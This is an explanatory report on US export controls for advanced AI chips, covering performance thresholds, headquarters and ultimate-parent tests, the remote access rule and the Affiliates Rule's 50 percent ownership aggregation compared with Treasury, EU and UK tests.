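# Ownership and headquarters rules for buyers of advanced AI chips, and whether they reduce diversion

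## How AI chip export controls work and how chips are diverted

Export controls on AI chips are government rules on who abroad may buy, and lately who may rent, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. US controls are the most far-reaching because they also cover chips made outside the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian and dual-use goods. When BIS first restricted AI chips, in October 2022, the restrictions depended almost entirely on the destination country. BIS has since added tests based on where the buyer is headquartered, which company is at the top of its ownership chain (its ultimate parent) and, under a rule now suspended, who holds half its shares. BIS wants to prevent diversion, in which controlled chips,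 or the use of them, reach a party that the rules exclude, usually a Chinese company.

### What counts as an AI chip, and why numbers matter

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training or running an AI model. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Legally, an AI chip is a product classified under 3A090 on the BIS control list, or under 4A090 and some related entries for computers and servers that contain such chips.

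The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

and adds up the result over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each of these as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers going in.

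The Nvidia H100, a data center GPU often used as a unit of computing power, peaks at 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers. Doubling that gives 989.5 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 989.5 by the bit length of 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the same figure. The strictest class, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800, so the H100's TPP is 3.3 times the threshold.

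Multiplying by the bit length keeps the score steady when a manufacturer quotes speed in a different number format. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip's formats give different scores, the highest one counts. The score excludes speeds quoted for sparse matrices, where the chip skips the zeros.

One H100 is of little strategic interest. Developers train large models on thousands of chips wired together, and that capacity is what BIS wants to keep out of certain hands. Hence a second way into the strictest class, which BIS added in 2023: a TPP of only 1,600 is enough if the chip packs at least 5.92 points of TPP into each square millimeter of silicon. Otherwise a buyer could have ordered a larger number of smaller chips and ended up with the same total. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*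 (2026), the remote access rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, the agency counts "aggregate TPP" across whole data centers, with a line at 12 million, which 758 H100s just cross. BIS's stated worry is that computing power on this scale can train and run models useful for weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (Readers who open that rule will find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they expect "AI." An executive order requires it.)

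### How US jurisdiction follows a chip

Most leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule lets BIS control their sale from there to other countries, such as Malaysia. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad is "subject to the EAR" when it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or when it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. American design software and manufacturing equipment are so common in the industry that the rule covers nearly all advanced chips. BIS also applies this reasoning to Chinese designs. A May 2025 client note on Mondaq describes guidance in which the agency treated Huawei's Ascend chips as probably made in violation of US rules.

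An exporter has to determine whether an item is subject to the EAR, whether the particular transaction needs a license, and whether an exception removes that need. Some sales of items subject to the EAR therefore don't need a license.

The controls also apply after the first export, to any reexport from one foreign country to another and any transfer within a country. BIS counts a change to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, even if the chip doesn't move. Its November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), and a covered chip stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026). Nobody anywhere may buy, sell, store, finance, use or service an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred in connection with it,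 and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Any later owner who knows a server was smuggled therefore breaks the rules by using, storing or selling it, though a fine would be hard to collect from an owner in Shenzhen.

### Licenses, review policies and country groups

A license is BIS's permission for a transaction, and the exporter has to apply for it. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying. A review policy is BIS's announced way of deciding license applications, which may be to presume approval, presume denial, or judge case by case.

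The policy for reviewing license applications can matter more than the license requirement itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register in January, moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still need a license, but their chances of getting one have changed. Under the rule's conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to US customers for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen out unauthorized remote users.

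Where a license is necessary depends first on groups of countries, which BIS labels with a letter and a number.

| Group | Basis for membership | Effect on AI chips, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Close US allies | No license requirement from the destination alone |
| D:1 | National security concerns | License required |
| D:4 | Missile proliferation concerns; takes in much of the Middle East | License required |
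| D:5 | US arms embargo: China, Russia, Iran and 19 others | License required, and restrictions follow companies from these countries abroad |

A country can belong to several groups, and membership in A:5 (or in a smaller group of partners, A:6) cancels the license requirement that would come from a D group. BIS names Macau separately because it is not in D:5. Below, "restricted countries" means Macau and the D:5 countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil belong to none of the D groups in the table. Most buyers there could receive an H100 without a license until November 2026, when BIS imposed a license requirement on all five countries, citing the risk of diversion.

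### Three routes to the same computing power

Suppose an AI developer in Shanghai wants a thousand H100s and is not on the Entity List, the BIS list of named foreign parties to whom exports need a license. The developer has three main options.

A Chinese buyer can have the chips smuggled. A trading company in a third country orders the servers, names a local data center as the end user and sends them on to China. This always breaks the law, because the last leg is an unlicensed reexport to China, though the earlier legs may look legal. If the trading company belongs to local people working for a commission, an ownership rule would not cover it, because it has no Chinese owner.

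A Chinese company can buy the chips openly through a foreign subsidiary. Its Singapore branch, for example, orders in its own name and installs the servers in Singapore, and engineers in Shanghai log in remotely. BIS said in 2023 that credible open-source reporting had identified Chinese companies buying chips this way. These purchases were generally legal without a license before November 17, 2023, but have required one since then because the parent company is headquartered in China.

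Or it can rent. A Malaysian company with Malaysian owners buys the chips lawfully and sells time on them to Shanghai. National Law Review's account is that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of AI chips during these years, well above their economic weight. The authors assume that some of those chips went on to China, but they also ask why anyone would take the risk when renting appeared to be lawful. Since November 19, 2026 an arrangement of this kind needs a license once it passes 12 million aggregate TPP, which a thousand H100s would. Below that line, renting remains largely open. (BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered the largest rentals, a reading that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.)

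Another path is to design a chip in China and have a foreign factory make it. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that ended up with Huawei. The designer's identity is the one that matters in these cases, and BIS has separate rules for it.

### Why the 2022 controls left two routes open

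The October 2022 controls depended on a chip's destination. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists them as controls "for China," with only three license exceptions available, and BIS later added Macau. They strictly limited shipments to a developer in Shanghai but did not cover shipments to that developer's subsidiary in Singapore. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips had much the same limit. It applied to foreign-made chips bound for China or Macau, so a GPU shipped from Taiwan to Singapore could fall outside it.

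The Entity List was a partial backstop because its restrictions apply to a listed company wherever it takes delivery, but they apply only to companies named on the list. According to CSIS, a listed company such as Huawei could at the time get chips through an unlisted Chinese company or a non-Chinese company overseas.

Destination controls were even less able to cover rental, because they apply to shipments and renting computing power involves none. The chip stays in Malaysia while data and results cross the border. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's own reasoning, from its guidance on cloud computing, that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." Redrawing the restricted area would not have helped with either route, short of requiring a license for the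 whole world. Both routes served a Chinese company, and to reach that company BIS needed a test of who the customer was.

### Ownership, control and headquarters

"Who the customer is" can mean several things. Straits Compute, an invented data center company, has its head office and executives in Singapore. A Japanese pension fund holds 55 percent of its shares, a Chinese cloud company holds 30 percent and the staff hold 15 percent. The Chinese company's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, so the Chinese company casts 300 of every 370 votes, or 81 percent, and picks the board.

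Straits Compute has its headquarters in Singapore. Its ownership (the share of equity) is mostly Japanese, but control (the power to direct the company by whatever means) lies in China. It could buy chips under a rule that bars buyers headquartered in restricted countries, or one that bars buyers in which restricted parties hold 50 percent or more. A rule based on control would block it. The result of an ultimate parent test would depend on whether the test counts equity, which makes the Japanese fund the parent, or votes, which makes the Chinese fund the parent. If a shell company in the Cayman Islands held the Chinese stake, an investigator would also have to find the beneficial owner, the real person behind the intermediate firms, before any of these tests were much use.

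BIS uses more than one of these ideas, sometimes in a single rule. Under the remote access rule, the license requirement depends on headquarters and ultimate parent, but suppliers must also check for "direct or indirect ownership or control." If Straits Compute rented capacity from another data center, a supplier to that data center would have to find out about the Chinese stake, but might then conclude that it did not trigger a license requirement.

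### Barring suspect owners and favoring trusted ones

A government can use an ownership or headquarters test in two ways. It can allow sales in general but bar buyers with suspect owners, as BIS has done since 2023 with companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. Or it can restrict everyone in a given place and exempt buyers with trusted owners. The new license requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries exempts buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, provided that the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a similar arrangement for the United Arab Emirates, which exempts entities that the US government has approved in advance.

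Rules that favor buyers based on where they are headquartered are at least as old as rules that bar them on that basis. The October 2022 package had a separate provision for chipmaking tools going to plants in China whose companies were headquartered in the United States or an allied country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing framework, would have exempted buyers in 18 favored countries if their headquarters and any parent company were also in those countries. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

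In practice, the two kinds of rule differ in how they treat a buyer whose ownership nobody can establish. A barring rule lets that buyer get chips, so a suspect owner gains by hiding. BIS has tried to reduce this incentive in the remote access rule, which presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use if a data center doesn't supply adequate information about its customers. A favoring rule requires the unknown buyer to get a license from the start, which gives it a strong reason to disclose its owners. But it also burdens innocent buyers, such as a Brazilian bank with Brazilian shareholders, which now needs a license for its H100s.

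The two kinds of rule also affect smuggling differently. The locally owned trading company from the first route passes a barring rule because its owners are who they claim to be, but a favoring rule stops it until it finds an American company willing to place the order.

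## Barring buyers by headquarters and ultimate parent

Since November 17, 2023, BIS has required exporters to get a license to send AI chips to any company headquartered in a restricted country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one, wherever the chips are going. A Shanghai developer can therefore no longer legally avoid the license requirement by buying through its Singapore branch.

### What BIS changed in October 2023

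BIS published the requirement in October 2023 as section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. According to the wording quoted by Holland & Knight, it covers AI chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or one "whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" such a place. Suppose a software company in Shanghai belongs to a German group and wants servers for its Frankfurt office. The supplier needs a license because the company's headquarters are in China. The supplier would also need a license to sell the same servers to a Frankfurt company owned by a Shanghai group, but not to one owned by a German group.

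BIS also applied the test in its license review policy. Under the 2023 rule, exports to some countries that were not under a US arms embargo, such as Saudi Arabia, needed licenses. BIS announced a presumption of approval for these exports unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country, as a Chinese company's Saudi subsidiary would.

That difference has since produced an odd result. In January 2026 BIS moved certain chips bound for China itself to case-by-case review, but its notice in the Federal Register (2026) kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. For those chips, a Chinese company has had better odds applying from Shanghai than from Singapore. (Shipments to Shanghai come with volume limits and other conditions, which may be how BIS would defend the difference.)

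BIS wanted the 2023 package to further restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernizing its military, and it argued that AI models trained on these chips could improve weapons and surveillance systems. The headquarters and parent test addressed a narrower problem, reports of Chinese companies buying through foreign subsidiaries, but it follows from the same argument. Engineers in Shanghai can train a model on a server in Frankfurt about as well as on one in their own building, so a chip's location is a poor guide to who benefits from it. The same is true of servers they rent, which became important three years later.

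In January 2025 BIS moved the part of the requirement that covers the strictest class of chips into section 742.6, within the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. It was unclear whether BIS was still enforcing the older requirement, which was now in the same section. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the uncertainty in the trade, which lasted a year. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, stated that the requirement had never lapsed, because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. Two weeks later BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that this also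 applied to servers containing the chips.

Some sellers probably shipped without licenses in good faith during that year, and Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) raises the possibility of inadvertent violations. Their customers were also at risk, because the EAR forbid knowingly using or storing an illegally shipped chip. BIS therefore let "bona fide operators of data centers" go on using, storing and servicing their chips "until further notice," but did not define "bona fide." It gave exporters no similar relief and only referred them to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

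### What "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" mean

The EAR appear to define neither "headquarters" nor "ultimate parent." BIS uses both terms throughout its May 2026 guidance without explaining them, and lawyers writing about the November 2026 remote access rule, which uses the same test, paraphrase it differently. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the restricted companies as those headquartered in a restricted country or "ultimately owned by" a company that is. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes them as companies "owned or controlled" by people or entities in those countries, which is wider because it adds control and counts individuals as well as companies. These differences suggest that the regulations have no settled definition.

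Holland & Knight reads "ultimate parent" broadly, to include control, because BIS expects suppliers to find out whether a data center checks its customers for direct or indirect "ownership or control" by restricted parties. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because BIS's note concerns the questions a supplier must ask, while the license requirement still depends on headquarters and ultimate parent. BIS might want to know about control to spot a disguised parent, without treating every controlling shareholder as an ultimate parent.

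"Headquartered" is also ambiguous, because a company can be incorporated in one place, have its registered office in a second and its chief executive in a third. BIS can't mean incorporation alone, because that test would exempt Alibaba and Tencent, two of the largest technology groups in China, and all their subsidiaries. Both companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The natural reading is the place where senior managers run the business, but BIS has left exporters to work that out and to decide what to do when a management team is split between two cities. Morrison Foerster notes that China includes Hong Kong for US export control purposes, so the restriction also covers companies with head offices there.

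### Four buyers

The vagueness matters more in some countries than in others. Three of the four hypothetical buyers below are in Malaysia or Singapore, where almost every buyer without an American headquarters or parent has needed a license since November 19, 2026. For those three, the test now mainly affects how BIS reviews the application and whether earlier shipments were legal. For a buyer in Germany or Japan, it still determines whether the exporter needs a license.

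Kinabalu Cloud, in Kuala Lumpur, is wholly owned by a company in Shenzhen. Suppliers have needed a license to sell it AI chips since November 2023, even though its manager and most of its customers are Malaysian. Placing a Cayman company and a Singapore company between it and the Shenzhen parent would not remove this requirement, because only the company at the top of the ownership chain counts. The extra layers would make the parent harder to identify, however. A supplier who checked only the first shareholder would find a Singapore company and ship the chips, which is why Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace a customer's ownership to its beneficial owners.

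If a Chinese shareholder owns 40 percent of a Singapore company and a Singaporean family owns and votes the other 60 percent, the company has no Chinese parent on any reading. But if that 60 percent is spread over hundreds of small investors, and half of them by value vote, the Chinese shareholder casts 40 of every 70 votes, or 57 percent, and chooses the board. The company is then probably still outside the test on Milbank's wording, because nobody in China owns most of it, but it is inside on Jones Day's. A board seat, a veto over budgets or a contract to run the data center would raise the same question of whether the company has a Chinese parent, even with a much smaller stake.

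A cautious supplier will apply for a license or turn the customer away. This burdens suppliers and customers, though the effect is hard to measure. One commenter on the October 2022 controls warned BIS that companies unsure of the rules would "over-comply" and give up legitimate trade. BIS disagreed that its rules were so hard to understand, but it simplified some of the chip thresholds in response.

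Suppose two engineers start an AI company in Hangzhou, then set up a new parent company in Singapore and move there with their senior staff, keeping a development team in Hangzhou. The requirement covers a company that "is" headquartered in a restricted country, and does not mention where the company began or its founders' citizenship. If the move is real, the requirement no longer covers the company. But if the chief executive still spends three weeks of every month in Hangzhou, an exporter would be unwise to rely on the Singapore address.

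The case is harder if the founders move the head office but stay in Hangzhou and own 70 percent of the shares in their own names. Real AI companies have made moves of this kind. The founders control the company from China, but they are people, and the requirement as written concerns a parent *company*. National Law Review quotes BIS's worry that companies will avoid the remote access rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs." For that rule, BIS responded by making suppliers check for ownership or control by any *person* located in a restricted country, which would turn up the two founders. BIS has not spelled out whether the supplier then needs a license.

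If a Shanghai manufacturer and a German one each own half of a Frankfurt company that trains models for factory robots, the company is headquartered in Germany, but its ultimate parent is unclear. One can argue that it has none, since neither partner has a majority, or that it has two, one of them in Shanghai. The partners' agreement may give one side a casting vote or the right to appoint the chief executive, but that settles the question only if the rule defines a parent by control.

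The headquarters and parent test sets no ownership percentage, unlike the Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended until January 10, 2027. That rule covers any company "at least 50 percent" owned by parties on the Entity List (BIS 2025), so it includes a company split evenly between listed and unlisted owners. The lack of a percentage in the headquarters and parent test could mean that "parent" has its ordinary sense of a majority owner. It could equally mean that BIS wanted room for judgment. An exporter who needs certainty can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

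The partners could also change their ownership shares after the servers arrive. If the Germans sold a tenth of the venture to their Shanghai partner a year later, the venture would have a Chinese parent, though the servers would not have moved. BIS did not say in its May 2026 guidance whether the venture would then need a license to keep the servers.

### Whom a chip is "for"

In the preamble to its November 2026 rule, BIS said that the 2023 requirement also covers two situations in which the buyer and the user may be different companies. It based this on the words "for an entity." According to the passage that Holland & Knight quotes, the requirement has "never been limited only to" shipments that a restricted company receives or uses on site. It also applies when a restricted company is the direct or indirect purchaser, and when it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center,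 which BIS defines as using more than 50 percent of the total computing power.

The purchaser half is easy to accept. Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders and pays for servers and has them delivered to a Thai-owned data center in Bangkok, which runs them for a fee. The consignee, the party that receives the goods, is Thai, but most people would still say the servers were for the Chinese company. "Indirectly" is harder to interpret. If the Chinese company instead pays three years' rent in advance and the Thai company buys the servers with that money, BIS's wording doesn't settle whether the Chinese company has indirectly purchased them.

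The remote user part of the old requirement depends on the customer's share of a data center's chips. In a data center with 1,000 H100s, a Chinese customer must rent at least 501 to be the primary user. Those 501 chips total about 7.9 million aggregate TPP, below the 12 million at which the new data center control begins, so the data center can need a license under the old requirement alone. A Chinese customer that rents 2,000 of 10,000 chips is far below half, so only the new control applies.

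Several details of the 50 percent line are still open. BIS has not explained whether "total compute" means computing power installed or in use. The difference matters a great deal when a new data center's first tenant is Chinese and its other halls are empty. It is also unclear whether two unrelated Chinese customers with 30 percent each would count separately or together. A supplier has to judge all this before shipping, from the data center's forecasts.

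BIS says none of this is new, and its critics mostly dispute that claim. National Law Review calls the reading retroactive and notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention providing computing power as a service. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that cloud computing falls outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed that advice in 2014. On that basis, Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states that US controls did not bar remote access before November 2026. WilmerHale adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the agency's authority to cloud access, apparently because BIS thought it needed the new power. Congress has not passed the bill.

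BIS could reply that the advisory opinions concern the service a cloud company provides to its customer, while section 744.23 concerns the earlier shipment of hardware to the cloud company. That shipment is an export whatever happens afterward, so it is fair to ask whom it is for, and "for" is broader than "to."

The part of BIS's reading of "for an entity" that covers purchasers looks sound as an account of what the 2023 text meant. The part that covers remote users looks like a new rule, and it would look sensible if BIS had presented it as one. In its May 2026 guidance, six months before it announced the reading, BIS described the same requirement as covering exports "to entities" with a restricted headquarters in one paragraph and items "for entities" of that kind in another. Neither paragraph mentioned remote users, though the guidance was meant to clear up confusion about this requirement.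 The 50 percent figure is even harder to find in the words "for an entity."

The claim has practical consequences because BIS also wrote that "entities in violation of this requirement should submit a voluntary self disclosure." BIS normally counts such a report in the company's favor when it sets a penalty. For example, a distributor might have sold servers in 2024 to a Malaysian data center, knowing that a Chinese company would rent most of them. If the distributor reports the sale, it accepts BIS's reading of the rule, which it might have defeated in court. If it stays silent and BIS prevails, it loses the credit for reporting. The data center also faces uncertainty, because BIS has not made clear whether its November statement counts as the "further notice" that would end the May reprieve for "bona fide" operators.

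### The designer test for foundries and packagers

A company that designs an AI chip and has a foreign foundry make it doesn't buy the chip in the usual sense. It sends a design file to the foundry, which makes the silicon and often ships it to a packager, which assembles and tests the finished product. Those shipments may be between two harmless companies. The foundry needs to know whose design it is making and whether the chip is an AI chip, because a designer with something to hide will describe it as something else.

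In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), BIS told foundries and packagers to presume that advanced logic chips belong to the strictest class, 3A090.a, unless one of several facts overcomes the presumption. One such fact is the designer's status as "approved" or "authorized." BIS puts approved designers on a list after a request. Authorized designers qualify by meeting criteria in the regulations, and Holland & Knight notes that a company headquartered outside Taiwan and the allied country groups A:1 and A:5 cannot meet them.

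The other way to overcome the presumption is to show that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The count has to come from a trustworthy source, either a foundry that packages the chip itself outside the restricted countries or a packager that BIS has approved.

This second way depended on the chip, and designers from almost anywhere could benefit from it until November 2026, when BIS closed it to designers in certain countries. The following account of the position in early December 2026 combines Legal 500 and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

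| Who designed the chip | Can the foundry or packager overcome the presumption? |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | Yes, on the designer's status |
| Any other designer located in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in, a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | No |
| Any other designer from elsewhere | Yes, with a verified transistor count |

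If the presumption still applies and the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry or packager needs a license to send the chip anywhere in the world. According to National Law Review, this requirement is in section 744.23(a)(3), along with the headquarters and parent test for buyers.

BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies headquartered in certain countries that use advanced production capacity in third countries. The argument resembles the one for the buyer test. A Chinese designer that orders from a factory in Taiwan gets the use of equipment it could not import, just as a Chinese company's Singapore branch got the use of chips its head office could not import. The sale of chips to Huawei also gave BIS a reason not to rely on what a foundry's customer declares about its product.

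The two tests treat unknown companies very differently, though. The buyer test is a barring rule, so a buyer with an obscure owner can escape it. For a chip that stays within the presumption, the designer test works like a favoring rule, and an obscure designer needs a license until it qualifies. This was practical for BIS because few companies design advanced chips and few factories can make them, so it can vet designers by name. It could not vet every server buyer in the world that way.

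The stricter test catches designers with no link to China, including those in Israel, and still relies partly on declarations of headquarters. A front company that sets up a real office in an A:5 country, with local directors and an undisclosed backer in Shenzhen, might pass for an authorized designer, depending on how carefully the foundry checks.

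## Barring buyers by a 50 percent ownership stake

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, extends the restrictions on parties BIS has listed by name to any foreign company in which they together hold at least 50 percent of the equity. The headquarters and parent test has no such threshold. Exporters must identify a company's shareholders and add up the listed parties' stakes, but they don't have to decide what counts as a "parent." The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it through January 10, 2027. It will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

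### The older "legally distinct" standard

*Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the Federal Register notice containing the rule, describes the standard that the rule replaced. A listing covered the company that BIS named and any branch in the same country that was not "legally distinct" from it. It did not cover a legally separate subsidiary, even a wholly owned one, unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. It usually did not cover offices abroad either. In BIS's example, exporters could supply a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia unless BIS had listed the office or they had information that the goods were for the listed company.

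A listed company could therefore register a new subsidiary, and BIS would have to find it, make a case against it and publish another rule. Matt Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at BIS, complained of "how easy it can be" for a listed company to do this, according to Kharon (2025), a firm that sells data on corporate ownership. Even without the Affiliates Rule, a general prohibition in the EAR applies whenever an exporter has reason to know that a company is acting as a front for a listed one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. To enforce that prohibition, BIS has to prove what the exporter had reason to know, while under the Affiliates Rule it only has to prove who owned the shares.

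### Adding up the stakes

The exporter first adds up the stakes of all the buyer's direct shareholders that are on certain US lists. The rule applies if the total is 50 percent or more. The lists are the Entity List, the Military End-User List (foreign companies that BIS has linked to armed forces) and part of the Treasury Department's list of sanctioned parties, including those sanctioned over Russia, terrorism, weapons proliferation or drug trafficking.

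The rule covers a buyer if listed parties together own at least 50 percent of it. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed parties with stakes of 30 and 20 percent, where the rule applies though neither has a majority. It would apply even if the two owners didn't know each other. If they held 30 and 19 percent, it would not apply. The owners can also be on different lists, as in Kharon's example of a party on the Entity List and another on the Military End-User List with 25 percent each.

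Some shareholders are not listed themselves but have listed owners. The exporter does the same sum for each of them, working down from the top of the ownership chain. If listed parties own 50 percent or more of a shareholder, the exporter treats it as listed and adds its whole stake to the buyer's total; otherwise, the exporter leaves that stake out. The exporter does not multiply percentages along the chain.

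As a result, the rule can apply when a listed company has a small economic interest in the buyer and not apply when it has a larger one. If a listed company owns 50 percent of a holding company that owns 50 percent of the buyer, its economic interest in the buyer is only 25 percent, but the rule applies because the holding company counts as listed and owns half the buyer. If the listed company instead owns 49 percent of a holding company that owns all of the buyer, its interest is 49 percent, but the rule doesn't apply.

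BIS's example confirms the first result. Listed Companies A and B own 35 and 15 percent of Company C, which owns 50 percent of Company D, and BIS treats both C and D as restricted. BIS's examples don't include the second chain, but Treasury has published a similar one for its own 50 percent rule, which BIS copied. In that example, reproduced by ACSS, an association of sanctions specialists, a sanctioned person owns 25 percent of each of two companies, which each own half of a third. Treasury does not consider the third company blocked.

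| Listed party's holdings | Economic interest in the buyer | Does the Affiliates Rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of a company that owns 50% of the buyer | 25% | Yes, like BIS's Company D |
| 25% of each of two companies that each own 50% of the buyer | 25% | No, if BIS follows Treasury's example |
| 49% of a company that owns all of the buyer | 49% | No |
| 49% of a company that owns 90% of the buyer, plus 10% of the buyer directly | 54.1% | Probably not |

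The last row depends on what "indirectly" means. Treasury's definition, which Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* reproduces, counts shares held through another company only if blocked persons own at least half of that company. By that definition, the listed party's total is 10 percent. BIS based its guidelines on Treasury's, so it would probably reach the same answer, but an exporter with this customer should ask first.

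BIS can defend the method because its concern is diversion, not who collects the dividends. Someone with half the shares can usually block a decision, so a chain of 50 percent stakes gives the listed company leverage at each step. This defense weakens as the chain gets longer, since the listed company indirectly owns only about 3 percent of the fifth company down. It also doesn't justify exempting a 49 percent stake, since a 49 percent shareholder normally runs the company when the other shares are spread among hundreds of small investors.

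### Whose restrictions apply

If a buyer's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest set applies. In BIS's example, Company A owns 35 percent of Company C, and Company B owns 15 percent. Exports to A need a license for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. B faces a narrower license requirement and case-by-case review. A's restrictions apply to C, and would still apply if the two stakes were swapped.

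A small shareholder can therefore determine whether the rule covers a buyer and which restrictions apply. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, describes a company in which a party on the Military End-User List owns 45 percent and a party on the Entity List owns 10 percent. The company faces the same restrictions as the 10 percent owner, and without that owner the rule would not cover it. If the small owner is one of the Huawei companies for which BIS has a special foreign direct product rule, some foreign-made goods also come under US control. This adds little for AI chips, because BIS already controls foreign-made ones worldwide.

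### Unknown percentages

Exporters often know that a listed company owns part of a buyer but not how much, so BIS added Red Flag 29 to its list of warning signs. An exporter with "knowledge" of a listed owner must determine the percentage and, if it can't, must get a license unless an exception applies. In effect, BIS treats an unknown stake as though it were at least 50 percent. A buyer with a 30 percent listed shareholder therefore has good reason to show exporters its share register, because a documented 30 percent stake requires only further inquiry, while an undocumented one requires a license.

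The incentive is weaker for a buyer that can hide the listed owner completely. The exporter then has no "knowledge," and the red flag doesn't arise. BIS deals with this through strict liability, so an exporter that ships to a company half owned by listed parties has broken the rule even if it didn't know about the ownership, though its ignorance may reduce the penalty. ArentFox Schiff found that the agency's FAQs did not specify how much checking would satisfy BIS when nothing looks wrong.

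Smaller stakes do not by themselves create a license requirement, but BIS warns exporters about "significant minority ownership" and shared directors. It also reserves the right to list a company with such ties by name.

### Owners and companies outside the rule

The Affiliates Rule applies only to foreign companies. If a listed Chinese company owned all of a data center company in Texas, the rule would not stop the Texas company from buying H100s there. Sending the chips to Shanghai would require a license, as it would for anyone. The exclusion is understandable because export controls normally begin at the border, but engineers in Shanghai could still use the chips remotely.

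The rule also extends restrictions only from owners to the companies they own, as Kharon explains. If BIS lists a subsidiary, its parent and the parent's other subsidiaries can still buy. Smugglers in particular can exploit this. When BIS lists a Singapore trading company, the unlisted businessman who owns it can start a second company with his own money, and no listed party owns any of it. To block the new company, BIS would have to list it or him, or prove that it was a front.

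The rule does not cover subsidiaries of companies that appear only on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). BIS may also exempt particular affiliates on request, and it expected 35 such requests a year.

### How Treasury, the EU and the UK draw the line

Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) has a more severe 50 percent rule, which bars Americans from almost all dealings with a company it covers, whereas BIS's rule requires licenses for goods subject to the EAR. BIS chose the same percentage partly so that exporters could reuse the ownership checks they already run for sanctions, though it invited comments on a lower one. OFAC once looked for a single sanctioned owner with 50 percent, but in August 2014 it began adding several owners' stakes together, according to a note on Mondaq from that month. It still generally adds only the stakes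 of owners under the same type of sanction, Cleary Gottlieb writes, so BIS is stricter on this point because it adds stakes across different lists.

The European Union and the United Kingdom test for control as well as ownership, which neither American test does. Their tests come from asset-freezing rules and don't govern chip sales, but they are the obvious models if BIS wanted to add control. The EU test covers ownership of 50 percent or more, or signs of control such as the power to appoint most of the board. Britain's Russia sanctions regulations of 2019 cover a company if a sanctioned person has more than 50 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint most of the board, or could reasonably be expected to get their way in its affairs.

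The table applies the tests to four buyers, assuming that the suspect owners are on the relevant list. The third buyer is Straits Compute, the invented Singapore company whose Chinese shareholder has a minority of the equity but most of the votes.

| Suspect owner's position | BIS and Treasury | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unconnected owners with 30% and 20% | Inside | Inside | Outside unless they act together |
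| One owner with exactly 50% and no control | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| One owner with 30% of equity and 81% of votes | Outside | Inside | Inside |
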